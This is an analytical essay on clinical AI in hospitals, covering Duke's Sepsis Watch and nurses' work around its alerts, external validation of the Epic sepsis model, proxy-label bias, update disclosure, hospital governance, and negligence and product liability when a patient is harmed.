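The nurses' formal job was to read a record and make a call, but they also had to persuade physicians in another department to take the call seriously. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019, for about 35 minutes each. All 15 were volunteers, and four had helped to develop the programme.

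The nurses thought the system was accurate and preferred it to the scoring method they had used before. The physicians were less impressed. One said every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it brought no new information. Another had noticed that calls tended to come an hour after ordering blood cultures, the standard test for infection in the blood. If the model gave that order a lot of weight, it was partly detecting a suspicion the physician already had. A physician in the same study also complained that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call.

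These reactions partly reflect what each group could see. The nurses used the app all day, and the project team gave them figures on its success. Physicians saw only the interruptions, and several asked to hear about cases the system had caught that they had missed. Only about one in five patients above the high-risk threshold had sepsis, so even a useful system would have produced many calls that seemed pointless to the person answering them.

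Physicians sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses developed workarounds. One told Sandhu that she opened a call by giving her name and saying that the patient had come up as high risk. She then mentioned his cough and the tests and antibiotics he had already had, to prove that she had read the record, and asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Other nurses timed their calls for when a physician was likely to be receptive, or saved up several patients for one conversation, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which relays reporting by STAT News.

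In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". In their account, the new system disrupted established ways of working between doctors and nurses, and the nurses repaired them. Elish had been studying the project since its early stages, when she spent about 20 hours interviewing staff and 15 hours observing the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit (Elish, 2018). Her study with Watkins lasted two years, according to PS News (2023).

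Repair work includes emotional labour, such as staying friendly with someone who resents the call, and HealthExec's article describes its toll on nurses' well-being. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations undervalue this work because they credit only the people who build the model. A hospital that buys similar software without noticing what the nurses did may leave no time for it in anyone's shift, and then conclude that the software doesn't work.

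### Who gained authority and who kept the responsibility

Sepsis Watch gave nurses a new kind of influence. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital could now ask an emergency physician about the physician's patient and keep asking until the treatment was complete, but she could not order anything. One nurse told Sandhu that urging a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well" because the two teams didn't know each other. She thought it might be different if she worked in the emergency department. According to MIT's account of research on hospital AI projects, physicians felt overridden but became more receptive when nurses took care to protect their autonomy.

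The physician still made the decision and remained responsible for it. In the early weeks, some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls were related to lawsuits. They feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The fear was understandable, because a physician who missed early sepsis could now appear to have ignored a warning rather than failed to notice the signs. Staff moved a patient to the "Screened" list only after the physician had said by phone that no treatment was needed, which presumably left a record of the refusal.

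The physician on shift, however, had no control over when the calls came and no access to the screen that prompted them. This resembles the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe, though Duke's physicians had some influence as a group. Two of them joined the project team, and clinicians helped choose the threshold for a high-risk patient. Control had moved from the individual physician to a committee that included physicians, but the individual still had to answer for each patient. This is more defensible than letting a vendor make the choices alone, but it does little for a physician who disagrees with the committee and was not on it.

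Responsibility also explains some of the radiologists' caution. One who diagnosed lung cancer told Lebovitz et al. that she knew of no colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "you're still responsible". If every radiologist reasons this way, they will stay careful, but the hospital should not expect the tool to save them time.

### Reasons that colleagues will accept

Clinicians have to justify their decisions to each other and to courts and regulators. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue that designers of explainable AI overlook this because they picture a single user at a screen. Their evidence comes from ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and of meetings where specialists from several fields plan a patient's treatment. In those settings, staff continually showed one another and the organisation that they were acting properly.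 A clinician who uses an AI system's output will have to build it into her own justification, and her trustworthiness will suffer if that justification fails.

Procter and colleagues distinguish formal accounts, such as minutes or written explanations, from situated ones. A formal account stays much the same whoever reads it, while a speaker fits a situated account to a particular listener and moment, and can rephrase it if the listener looks puzzled. People who share enough background often need no account at all. Procter and colleagues cite Harold Garfinkel's research at a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. He thought the patient files lacked important information, but they made sense to staff who knew the people and routines involved. Software that learns from such files lacks the background knowledge that staff use to fill the gaps.

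The nurse's telephone call was a situated account, unlike Duke's fact sheet, which was a formal one. She could not explain why the model had given the patient a high score, but she could give reasons from his record to suspect sepsis, and the physician could question her about them. Those reasons were probably more useful for deciding on treatment than an explanation of the calculation.

This worked less well when the record still contained little information. Nurses told Sandhu that they felt uncomfortable assessing a high-risk patient on minimal information, and they often waited for more results before calling. Waiting protected their credibility, but it also used up some of the hours of warning the system was meant to provide. An early prediction is most valuable before a patient looks ill, when a nurse has the least evidence to support it. An explanation of the score might have helped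 at that stage if it had pointed to something in the record that the nurse could verify.

The bone-age radiologists had a similar difficulty. One said that if anyone asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years 8 months, she would have to admit that she didn't. She could suspect the tool was right and still be unwilling to put its figure in a report she had to defend. Procter and colleagues' argument fits this case well. Their fieldwork shows how clinicians justify decisions to colleagues, but their suggestions for designing AI systems are still proposals.

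### Newer evidence

More recent interviews suggest that many experienced clinicians use AI mainly to confirm what they have already decided. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Twenty-five had used skin-imaging tools with AI, either with patients or in research. They tended to treat the tool as a "checker", and as a real second opinion only in a few finely balanced cases. Some were wary of letting it influence them at all. One dermatologist described switching the AI off because it circled every tiny change in a patient's skin, then comparing the photographs by eye.

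That dermatologist sounds much like the breast radiologists, who also learned to disregard a tool that marked too much. The lung radiologists also consulted the software last, but they let it change their diagnoses. Interviews cannot show how often the skin specialists did the same without remembering it, and Partridge and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional contacts. Their interviewees also pointed out that inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from expert guidance but are the least able to recognise when it is wrong, a problem that neither group of radiologists solves.

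Newer evidence conflicts more clearly with the finding that AI adds to the workload. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a large Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI-supported reading cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% compared with the standard two readings per mammogram, and cancer detection rose. The results probably differ because the Swedish programme changed who read what, while the American hospital added a tool to an otherwise unchanged routine. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that decision support in general alters workflows and decision authority, and raises the risk of burnout when managers do not redesign the work around it. Modi offers no fieldwork, but the contrast between the two breast-imaging services supports the argument.

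Redesigning clinical work around AI changes the tasks left to people. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about a system for detecting early signs of oesophageal cancer, held with 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and policy experts. Participants expected pathologists to move from processing slides to overseeing the software, and to spend their days on the hardest cases. Some worried about how trainees would learn without easy ones. These were predictions, and nobody had yet observed the new role. The healthcare professionals said they could do without a detailed account of the software, but they wanted to know why it had flagged a particular area of a slide, just as the radiologists had with their scans.

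Nurses do not always have the intermediary role they had at Duke. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to get the patient into a room immediately. The alert reached Hart as an instruction from a senior colleague. At Duke, a nurse first read the record and then put a question to a physician, so there were two chances to decide that the software was wrong. One nurse's recollection cannot show how common the Nevada arrangement is, but it shows how a hospital can turn a prediction into an order without anyone deciding that it should.

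There is less evidence on how language-model assistants change daily work. Sánchez, who searched four databases in July and August 2026, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning with such a system, and it used written cases. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult took place in working clinics. Its figures show how often clinicians followed red-signal advice, but not whether they checked the advice against the patient, as the lung radiologists would have done, or dismissed it because the waiting room was full. The advice also went straight to the clinician, with no nurse to choose when to pass it on or add what she had read in the notes. A language model can give a fluent reason when asked, which Sarro could not do for Sepsis Watch. But a clinician who repeats that reason to a colleague still has to find support for it in the patient's record, and she may not have time.

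## What do administrators and technical teams decide?

Before a nurse at Duke phoned an emergency physician about a high-risk patient, other people had decided what the software would predict, which patients it would score, how high a score had to be to prompt a call and who would make that call. Duke's project team built its own system and wrote down many of these choices. A hospital that buys a finished product depends on similar choices, but the developer has already made some of them, and others may be recorded only as settings that someone entered during installation.

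For a purchased model, the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Decision | Who usually decides | What record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Senior administrators, often with a committee | Contract and committee minutes |
| Prediction target | The developer | Technical documents, often open only to customers |
| Alert threshold | A hospital committee, often guided by the developer | A software setting, with reasons only if someone wrote them down |
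| Population | The developer sets limits and the hospital chooses wards | Settings and exclusion rules |
| Who receives the alert | Clinical leaders and informatics staff | Workflow settings and training material |
| Monitoring | The hospital's technical team, if anyone | Test reports, if the hospital produces them |
| Updates | The developer issues them and the hospital may choose when to install them | Version history, often held by the developer |
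| Withdrawal | The committee that approved the system | Minutes, if anyone raised the question |

Most hospitals divide responsibility for predictive AI among several parties, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025). This may catch more mistakes, but it also risks the bystander effect that Bleher and Braun describe. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when the law may well apply but nobody is clearly responsible in practice for buying, testing, monitoring or correcting a system. Researchers have studied one of the cases, the Epic Sepsis Model, closely enough to show what most of the decisions in the table involve.

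### Buying the model

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model came as part of Epic's health-records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, so many hospitals had a sepsis model available without having to look for one. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that most hospitals with predictive AI still use models from their records vendor.

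A hospital that compares products may find little published evidence. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite an examination of 903 AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these, 505 had reported clinical performance studies, but only 41 of the 505 had a prospective study and only 12 a randomised one. Developers may have done other tests without publishing them, but these do not help a buyer who cannot see the results.

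### One alert in eight

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on data from 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

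In 1,000 such stays, 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not:

- Correct alerts: 0.33 × 70 ≈ 23, which leaves 47 patients with sepsis unflagged.
- False alerts: 0.17 × 930 ≈ 158.
- Share of alerts that are correct: 23 / (23 + 158) ≈ 13%, or about one in eight.

Even some of the 23 correct alerts would have given doctors no new information. Across the study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about five in every 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to deal with roughly 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped them treat sooner. MedCity News (2021) published a description of the "moral distress" that such warnings seemed to cause nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

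Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, but Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that it was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could only have added to the 47 missed patients. The researchers also used a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Version 1 scored 0.63, which a committee could not have improved by changing the threshold.

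### Choosing what to predict

Epic and the University of Michigan could both report their results honestly and still disagree about whether the model worked, partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use to claim payment. In Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and of little clinical use.

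Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore alert a doctor to an infection she already suspected, as Sepsis Watch may have done at Duke. HealthITAnalytics reported that in later Michigan research, the model's accuracy was only around 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the research team, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions.

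The definition of sepsis still matters for version 2. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters before considering clinical use, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports the results under three standard definitions. For the 9,704 patients admitted after a planned operation, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.91 under a definition based on the one used in US hospital quality reporting, 0.84 under the usual research definition, and 0.60 under the one for public-health surveillance. A committee deciding whether to run the model on surgical wards could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it saw.

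The best-known harm from a badly chosen target came from a different kind of system, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its developer had trained it to predict healthcare costs as a substitute for illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

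Sánchez classifies this error as "proxy-label misspecification", meaning that the developer trained the model to predict a poor stand-in for what the user cares about. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that tested it against its official target would have found little wrong. The researchers, who were independent of the developer, found the bias by comparing scores with patients' actual health. An explanation of one patient's score probably wouldn't have revealed the bias either, since it would have listed sensible-looking predictors of high spending.

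### Choosing patients and recipients

Even when the model's target is well chosen, the hospital must still decide where to use the model. Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Many of these patients are among those a hospital would most want to protect.

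Epic advises against relying on version 2 scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, because they vary too much. In the 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers had set the threshold there to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients on arrival, but a committee told only the 60% figure will overestimate how much sepsis the software can catch.

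Who should receive an alert depends on how many false alarms they can handle. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. For sepsis at any time during the stay, the number fell to between four and eight. The longer horizon might suit a nurse who keeps a watchlist, while a doctor interrupted during another task would need a larger share of alerts to be right. A hospital can also silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more likely to be right.

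### How many hospitals check

A hospital can discover most of these problems by testing the model on its own patients. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey. MedTech Dive reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had done so for bias, a figure the Association of Health Care Journalists also gives in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

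Figures for 2024 look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from the US government's health-technology office (ASTP), reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI within their records software rose to 71%. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of users evaluated their tools for accuracy, 74% checked for bias and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after installation. The two analyses may have counted evaluations differently, so it is hard to say how much practice improved in a year.

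Hospitals reported both sets of figures themselves, and readers can learn little about the quality of a test from a "yes". A hospital could have checked the cost algorithm for bias by comparing predicted with actual spending, and truthfully reported that it found no bias.

Monitoring has to be deliberate because clinicians cannot easily notice a gradual decline. Sánchez observes that a doctor can recognise advice that plainly does not fit the patient in front of her, but that nobody in routine use noticed the sepsis model's poor calibration across a whole population. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, use the term "silent failure" for a system that appears to run normally while becoming less useful. Hospitals and regulators have no consistent rule for how much decline should prompt action.

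### Replacing or withdrawing a model

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaced the billing-code target with a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital train the model on its own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at the four health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

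False alarms remain a problem. At Michigan, version 2 detected 60% of the sepsis cases studied, compared with 33% for version 1 in the 2021 audit, and both had 83% specificity. But only 13% of the encounters version 2 flagged involved sepsis, about the same share as in the audit. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different patients. Sepsis was also less common in the second study, which lowers the share of correct alerts even when a model improves.

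Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, 95 were using version 2, but more than 100 were still on version 1, four years after the Michigan audit. Some may have tested version 1 locally and found that it worked, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for it in outside tests. Others may never have discussed whether to switch.

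Withdrawing a system also gets harder once staff rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital is more likely to act on a bad result if it decides in advance what result would make it switch a model off and what staff would do instead.

### Telling users about updates

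Even an update that improves a model can surprise users who are used to the old version. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot tell why the same patient data now produce a different output. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject the two simplest policies: announcing every change, which would overwhelm clinicians with notices, and announcing none, which would leave them relying on habits that no longer fit the software.

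They propose that the provider choose a set of measures before launch, such as accuracy and stability, and record their values as a baseline. After each update it measures them again. If the system no longer meets its basic requirements, the provider must escalate, for example by restoring the old version. If it still meets them, the provider calculates how far the measures have moved, and discloses the update when the distance exceeds a set limit:

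Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of baseline values, mₜ is the list after the update, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the limit. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a sepsis model caught 60% of all cases and 50% of cases on surgical wards, and 20% of its alerts were correct. After an update, the figures are 62%, 38% and 21%. The distance is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.15, so with a limit of 0.10 the provider would have to tell users.

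Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with an imaginary system that advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains it after an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the advice changes for some elderly patients. Four days later, a registrar who is unaware of the change follows advice not to transfer a patient, who then deteriorates. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. Under the proposal, he would have seen a short on-screen notice that advice for patients over 75 might differ, with details one click away and a fuller record for auditors.

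The rule detects only changes in what the provider has chosen to measure. Without the surgical-ward figure, the distance in the sepsis example falls to 0.03 and nobody is told about the update, even though the model now misses many more surgical patients. The same problem arises in the stroke example, because average accuracy went up. Hospitals would need to help choose the measures, since they know which patients their staff worry about.

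Ferrario and Hatherley also want users to acknowledge each notice, as proof that they received it. They argue that later decisions would then rest on appropriate reliance. That seems too generous to the provider, because a registrar who taps "OK" during a night shift has learned that something changed, but not how to judge the patient in front of him. The log could also be used as evidence against him later. The proposal is more convincing where it requires the provider to document any decision that a change is too small to disclose, so that others can review it. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a hospital.

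### Who has to justify the choices

Liu and Liu argue that a hospital can follow every approval procedure and still fail to justify its actions to the people they affect. A regulator may clear the product and a committee may approve its installation without either explaining to patients why the hospital accepts one kind of error to avoid another. Liu and Liu call a choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it publicly.

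The threshold of 35 in the hypothetical sepsis case fits this description, because no one was responsible for explaining it to the surgical patients who bore the risk of a missed case. Better accuracy figures would have helped in choosing the threshold, but the choice also depends on how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm.

For any system with serious consequences, Liu and Liu set three minimum requirements. People affected by the system must be able to find out that it is in use. They must have a say before the hospital fixes the system's purpose and conditions. And the hospital must define in advance at least one event that allows a named person or body outside the project team to demand a review. A public record would give the system's purpose, its owner within the hospital, the results of local tests, the trade-offs accepted and the date of the next review. The hospital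 would also need the power to pause the software or return to an earlier version, a power that depends partly on its contract with the vendor.

One objection is that hospitals already make many such decisions without consulting the public, including how many nurses to put on a night shift and which patients to see first, and it is not obvious why a software threshold should need a more formal process. Liu and Liu would vary the scrutiny according to how serious the consequences are, how many people they affect, how hard they are to reverse and whether patients have a real choice. A sepsis score that runs unseen on every inpatient would rank high on most of these criteria, but so would night staffing. Their argument may therefore apply to more decisions than they intend, though that is hardly a reason to leave the software threshold unexplained.

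The burden of the scheme is a more practical worry. Liu and Liu acknowledge that it is untested and could delay useful systems, tire out patient representatives and favour large hospitals. They suggest that a small clinic could use its existing patient group, a standard form and its current safety lead. The least burdensome parts also look the most useful. If the hospital in the sepsis case had published one page giving the threshold, the expected number of missed cases and the name of the person in charge, the family would at least have known whom to ask.

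### Can local testing replace an explanation?

For decisions about the whole system, Alex London is largely right that proof that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. Administrators and technical teams decide whether to buy the system, where to set the threshold and when to switch it off. These decisions depend on how often the system is right, and a good local test is better evidence of that than explanations of many single scores would be.

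However, the sepsis studies show several ways the test can mislead. A hospital that borrows the developer's target can repeat the developer's mistake, as it would have with the cost algorithm. If it counts scores recorded after doctors have begun to act, it may credit the model with detecting what the doctors had already noticed. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop at their four health systems.

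Live alerts also make a model's accuracy harder to measure. Researchers usually count a patient as having a suspected infection if staff order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, and so help create the case that counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues raise this problem, but were reassured that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new model was introduced. A silent trial avoids the problem, which is a good reason to run one before staff come to depend on the alerts.

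Knowing how a model works can help people design these tests. Anyone who saw antibiotics among version 1's inputs could have guessed what was wrong and checked. This takes only a general description of the model, not an explanation of individual scores, and a hospital can reasonably ask for that description before buying. Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed version 2, according to the Mass General Brigham researchers.

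Local testing gives the doctor at the bedside only an average. She may learn that a quarter of the patients flagged at her hospital have sepsis, but not whether her patient is one of them, or whether his score is low only because a test result is missing. An accurate explanation of the score might help her spot the missing result. Otherwise she has to examine him, as she would have done anyway.

Many doctors aren't given even the average risk for patients with a particular score. The Mass General Brigham researchers warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, which isn't obvious from a number between 0 and 100. The hospital's technical team could use past records to calculate how many surgical patients with a score of 31 later developed sepsis, and show that figure beside the score.

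## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

The man in the hypothetical sepsis case went home with lasting kidney damage. To get compensation, he would need a legal claim against a particular defendant. Showing that he was treated late while software ran in the background would not be enough, and what else he had to prove would depend on whom he sued.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | How opacity gets in the way |
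|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by a clinician | The clinician or the employer | Care below a reasonable professional standard, which caused the harm | It is harder to say whether trusting the output was reasonable |
| Negligence by the hospital itself | The hospital | Careless choice, set-up, staffing or monitoring, which caused the harm | Very little, if the hospital kept records and test results |
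| Product liability | The developer | A defect in the product, which caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless | The claimant cannot inspect the model to find the defect |

The details differ between countries. Suppose first that the man's hospital belongs to the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

### The doctor and his employer

English courts judge doctors largely by the standards of other doctors. Under the 1957 *Bolam* decision, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what he did. The later *Bolitho* decision added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Expert witnesses would therefore argue whether a fast pulse and a slightly raised temperature, four days after a bowel operation, should have prompted blood tests or a call to a senior colleague.

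They would also argue about the missing alert. If the hospital had taught its staff that no alert meant only that the score was below 35, the junior doctor would look careless for treating the lack of an alert as reassuring. If the hospital had told them that the score catches sepsis early, the doctor's reliance on it would be easier to defend. A judge could decide this without learning how the model had arrived at 27.

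Even if the doctor was negligent, he would probably not pay the damages himself. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and a state-backed scheme would cover the damages. The doctor would still have to give evidence and might have to answer to the General Medical Council. In countries where hospital doctors often work as independent contractors, including the United States, the patient is more likely to sue the doctor personally.

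### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital also owes its patients duties of its own, and American courts call a breach of them "corporate negligence". In *Darnley* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have assessed him within thirty minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court found the NHS trust liable, even though no doctor or nurse had made a mistake.

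Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, applies similar reasoning to AI. She accepts that doctors may lack the time or knowledge to assess a tool, but thinks that someone on the hospital's procurement team must owe the patient and the doctor a duty to assess it, understand it and keep monitoring it. The man on the surgical ward could argue that the committee chose a threshold of 35 without counting the surgical patients it would miss, and that the hospital assigned nobody to watch scores that were rising but still below the threshold.

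Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a clinic that buys an accurate, time-saving system for early sepsis detection or cancer treatment and makes its physicians "controllers" who only check the output. Because checking takes less time, the clinic also gives them more patients. The physicians end up formally approving whatever the system recommends, including its errors. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that the physician may then take the blame for a workflow the clinic designed. A patient's lawyer could use the same facts against the clinic, because the rota and the number of patients per doctor are on record.

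This is probably the man's best claim, and the model's opacity barely affects it. He would need the committee's minutes, the staffing records and a count of past surgical patients whose scores never reached 35. The hospital could reply that a lower threshold would have taken staff away from other patients. A judge might accept that, but would have less reason to if the hospital had never counted those patients.

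### The developer and the defect

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if it took every care. The man might not be able to use the Act, because courts have held that software is not a "product" under it, according to the Medical Protection Society, a British not-for-profit organisation that defends and indemnifies doctors. Phillips says that the position is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review this area of law.

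If the Act did apply, he would have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect. One missed case does not prove this, because a model that catches 60% of sepsis cases at a given threshold misses 40%, and the hospital knew that when it set the threshold. He would need evidence that the model missed many more surgical patients than the developer had led its customers to expect. The developer holds most of that evidence, and an expert who cannot examine the model will struggle to identify what was wrong with it. Many American states also require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is hard to do without having seen the existing one.

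He could instead sue the developer for negligence, such as making inaccurate claims about how well the model worked or failing to warn of a known weakness. American developers may have two further defences. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Under pre-emption, federal approval of a medical device blocks some claims under state law. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, explains in *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* that a company loses this protection if it insists its software is not a medical device. The protection is also much weaker for devices that reached the market through the simpler clearance process, as most AI devices have.

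### Would earlier treatment have saved his kidneys?

Whichever claim he chose, the man would have to prove causation, and he could fail on this point even if he proved everything else. In English law, he must show that he would more likely than not have avoided the damage if the defendant had acted properly.

With a threshold of 30, an alert would have appeared by three o'clock, and antibiotics might have started at four rather than half past seven. The patient's compensation depends on how many of 100 patients like him, all with lasting kidney damage after treatment at half past seven, would have avoided it if treated at four. He receives full compensation if the number is 60, but nothing if it is only 40. In *Hotson* (1987), the House of Lords refused to compensate a boy for a delayed diagnosis that had deprived him of a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent hip disability. Some American states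 do compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

The research linking delayed treatment to higher mortality would help his case, but it concerns deaths across many patients and is weak evidence that delay damaged one man's kidneys. Timing also weakens any claim about the junior doctor's visit, because the hospital's review placed the onset of sepsis at about three, and blood tests at half past one might have found nothing. The man would find it easier to prove that the four and a half unattended hours after the visit had harmed him, even though the visit is the most obvious thing to complain about.

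Opacity affects liability mainly when the hospital has kept poor records. According to a proposed accountability framework published in Becker's Hospital Review, courts cannot determine causation unless someone can reconstruct which version of a model was running, what it displayed and how uncertain it was. A hospital that logged only alerts would have no record of a score that stayed at 31 and triggered none.

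### Few decided cases

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, screened about 800 American cases and found 51 decisions about software errors that physically injured people. Most concerned conventional software. The decisions involved faults in software that hospitals use to manage care, doctors' use of software when deciding on treatment, and faults in software inside devices such as implants and surgical robots. In one, *Lowe v. Cerner*, the claimants argued that a confusing ordering screen had led clinicians to believe they had scheduled care when they had not.

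Such cases help only partly with the sepsis claim. A court can judge a confusing screen by looking at it, but looking at a score does not reveal that it was too low, so the claimant needs statistics about other patients.

There are few signs of change since then. Healthcare Brew's *Are doctors liable when AI makes a mistake?* (April 2025) reported no notable AI malpractice suits. Richard Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, said in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that he had seen almost no such claims. He would be among the first to notice a wave of them. Phillips likewise says there is no English case law on medical AI.

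That does not mean AI has harmed few patients. Malpractice claims take years, and many settle without a judgment. Patients cannot complain about software they have never heard of, and in the sepsis case nobody had told the man or his family about the score. Insurers may miss some of these cases too. According to The Hospitalist, at least one does not ask doctors to list the technology they use, because it already insures the doctor who makes the decision.

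### The risk in following and the risk in refusing

The Medical Protection Society argues that clinicians may be accused of negligence if they reject a system's sound advice and the patient is harmed, but are also the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad advice. In the second case, they become the "liability sink" described earlier.

A doctor can be liable for following the software's advice or for ignoring it, and which risk is greater depends on whether the advice matches ordinary practice. Price, Gerke and Cohen reasoned in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that American law generally protects a doctor who gives standard care, even if the software correctly recommended something else. Richard Anderson says that a doctor who accepts a recommendation that departs from the standard of care is in legal jeopardy. The legally safest course is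 therefore to use the software to confirm what one would have done anyway. Most of the skin-cancer specialists Partridge and colleagues interviewed already used it this way, though they may have had purely clinical reasons.

A sepsis alert usually recommends ordinary steps, such as examining the patient, taking blood cultures and considering antibiotics. A doctor who dismisses one and turns out to be wrong has ignored a warning and also failed to do what most doctors would have done. That doctor is more exposed to liability than one who rejects a system's recommendation of an unusual drug dose.

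This balance could change if the standard of care comes to include AI, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests it may. If most hospitals used a system and it clearly improved care, a doctor who ignored it, or a hospital that never bought it, would find that decision harder to defend. The standard could shift without a court announcing it, as expert witnesses began to describe the software as part of normal practice.

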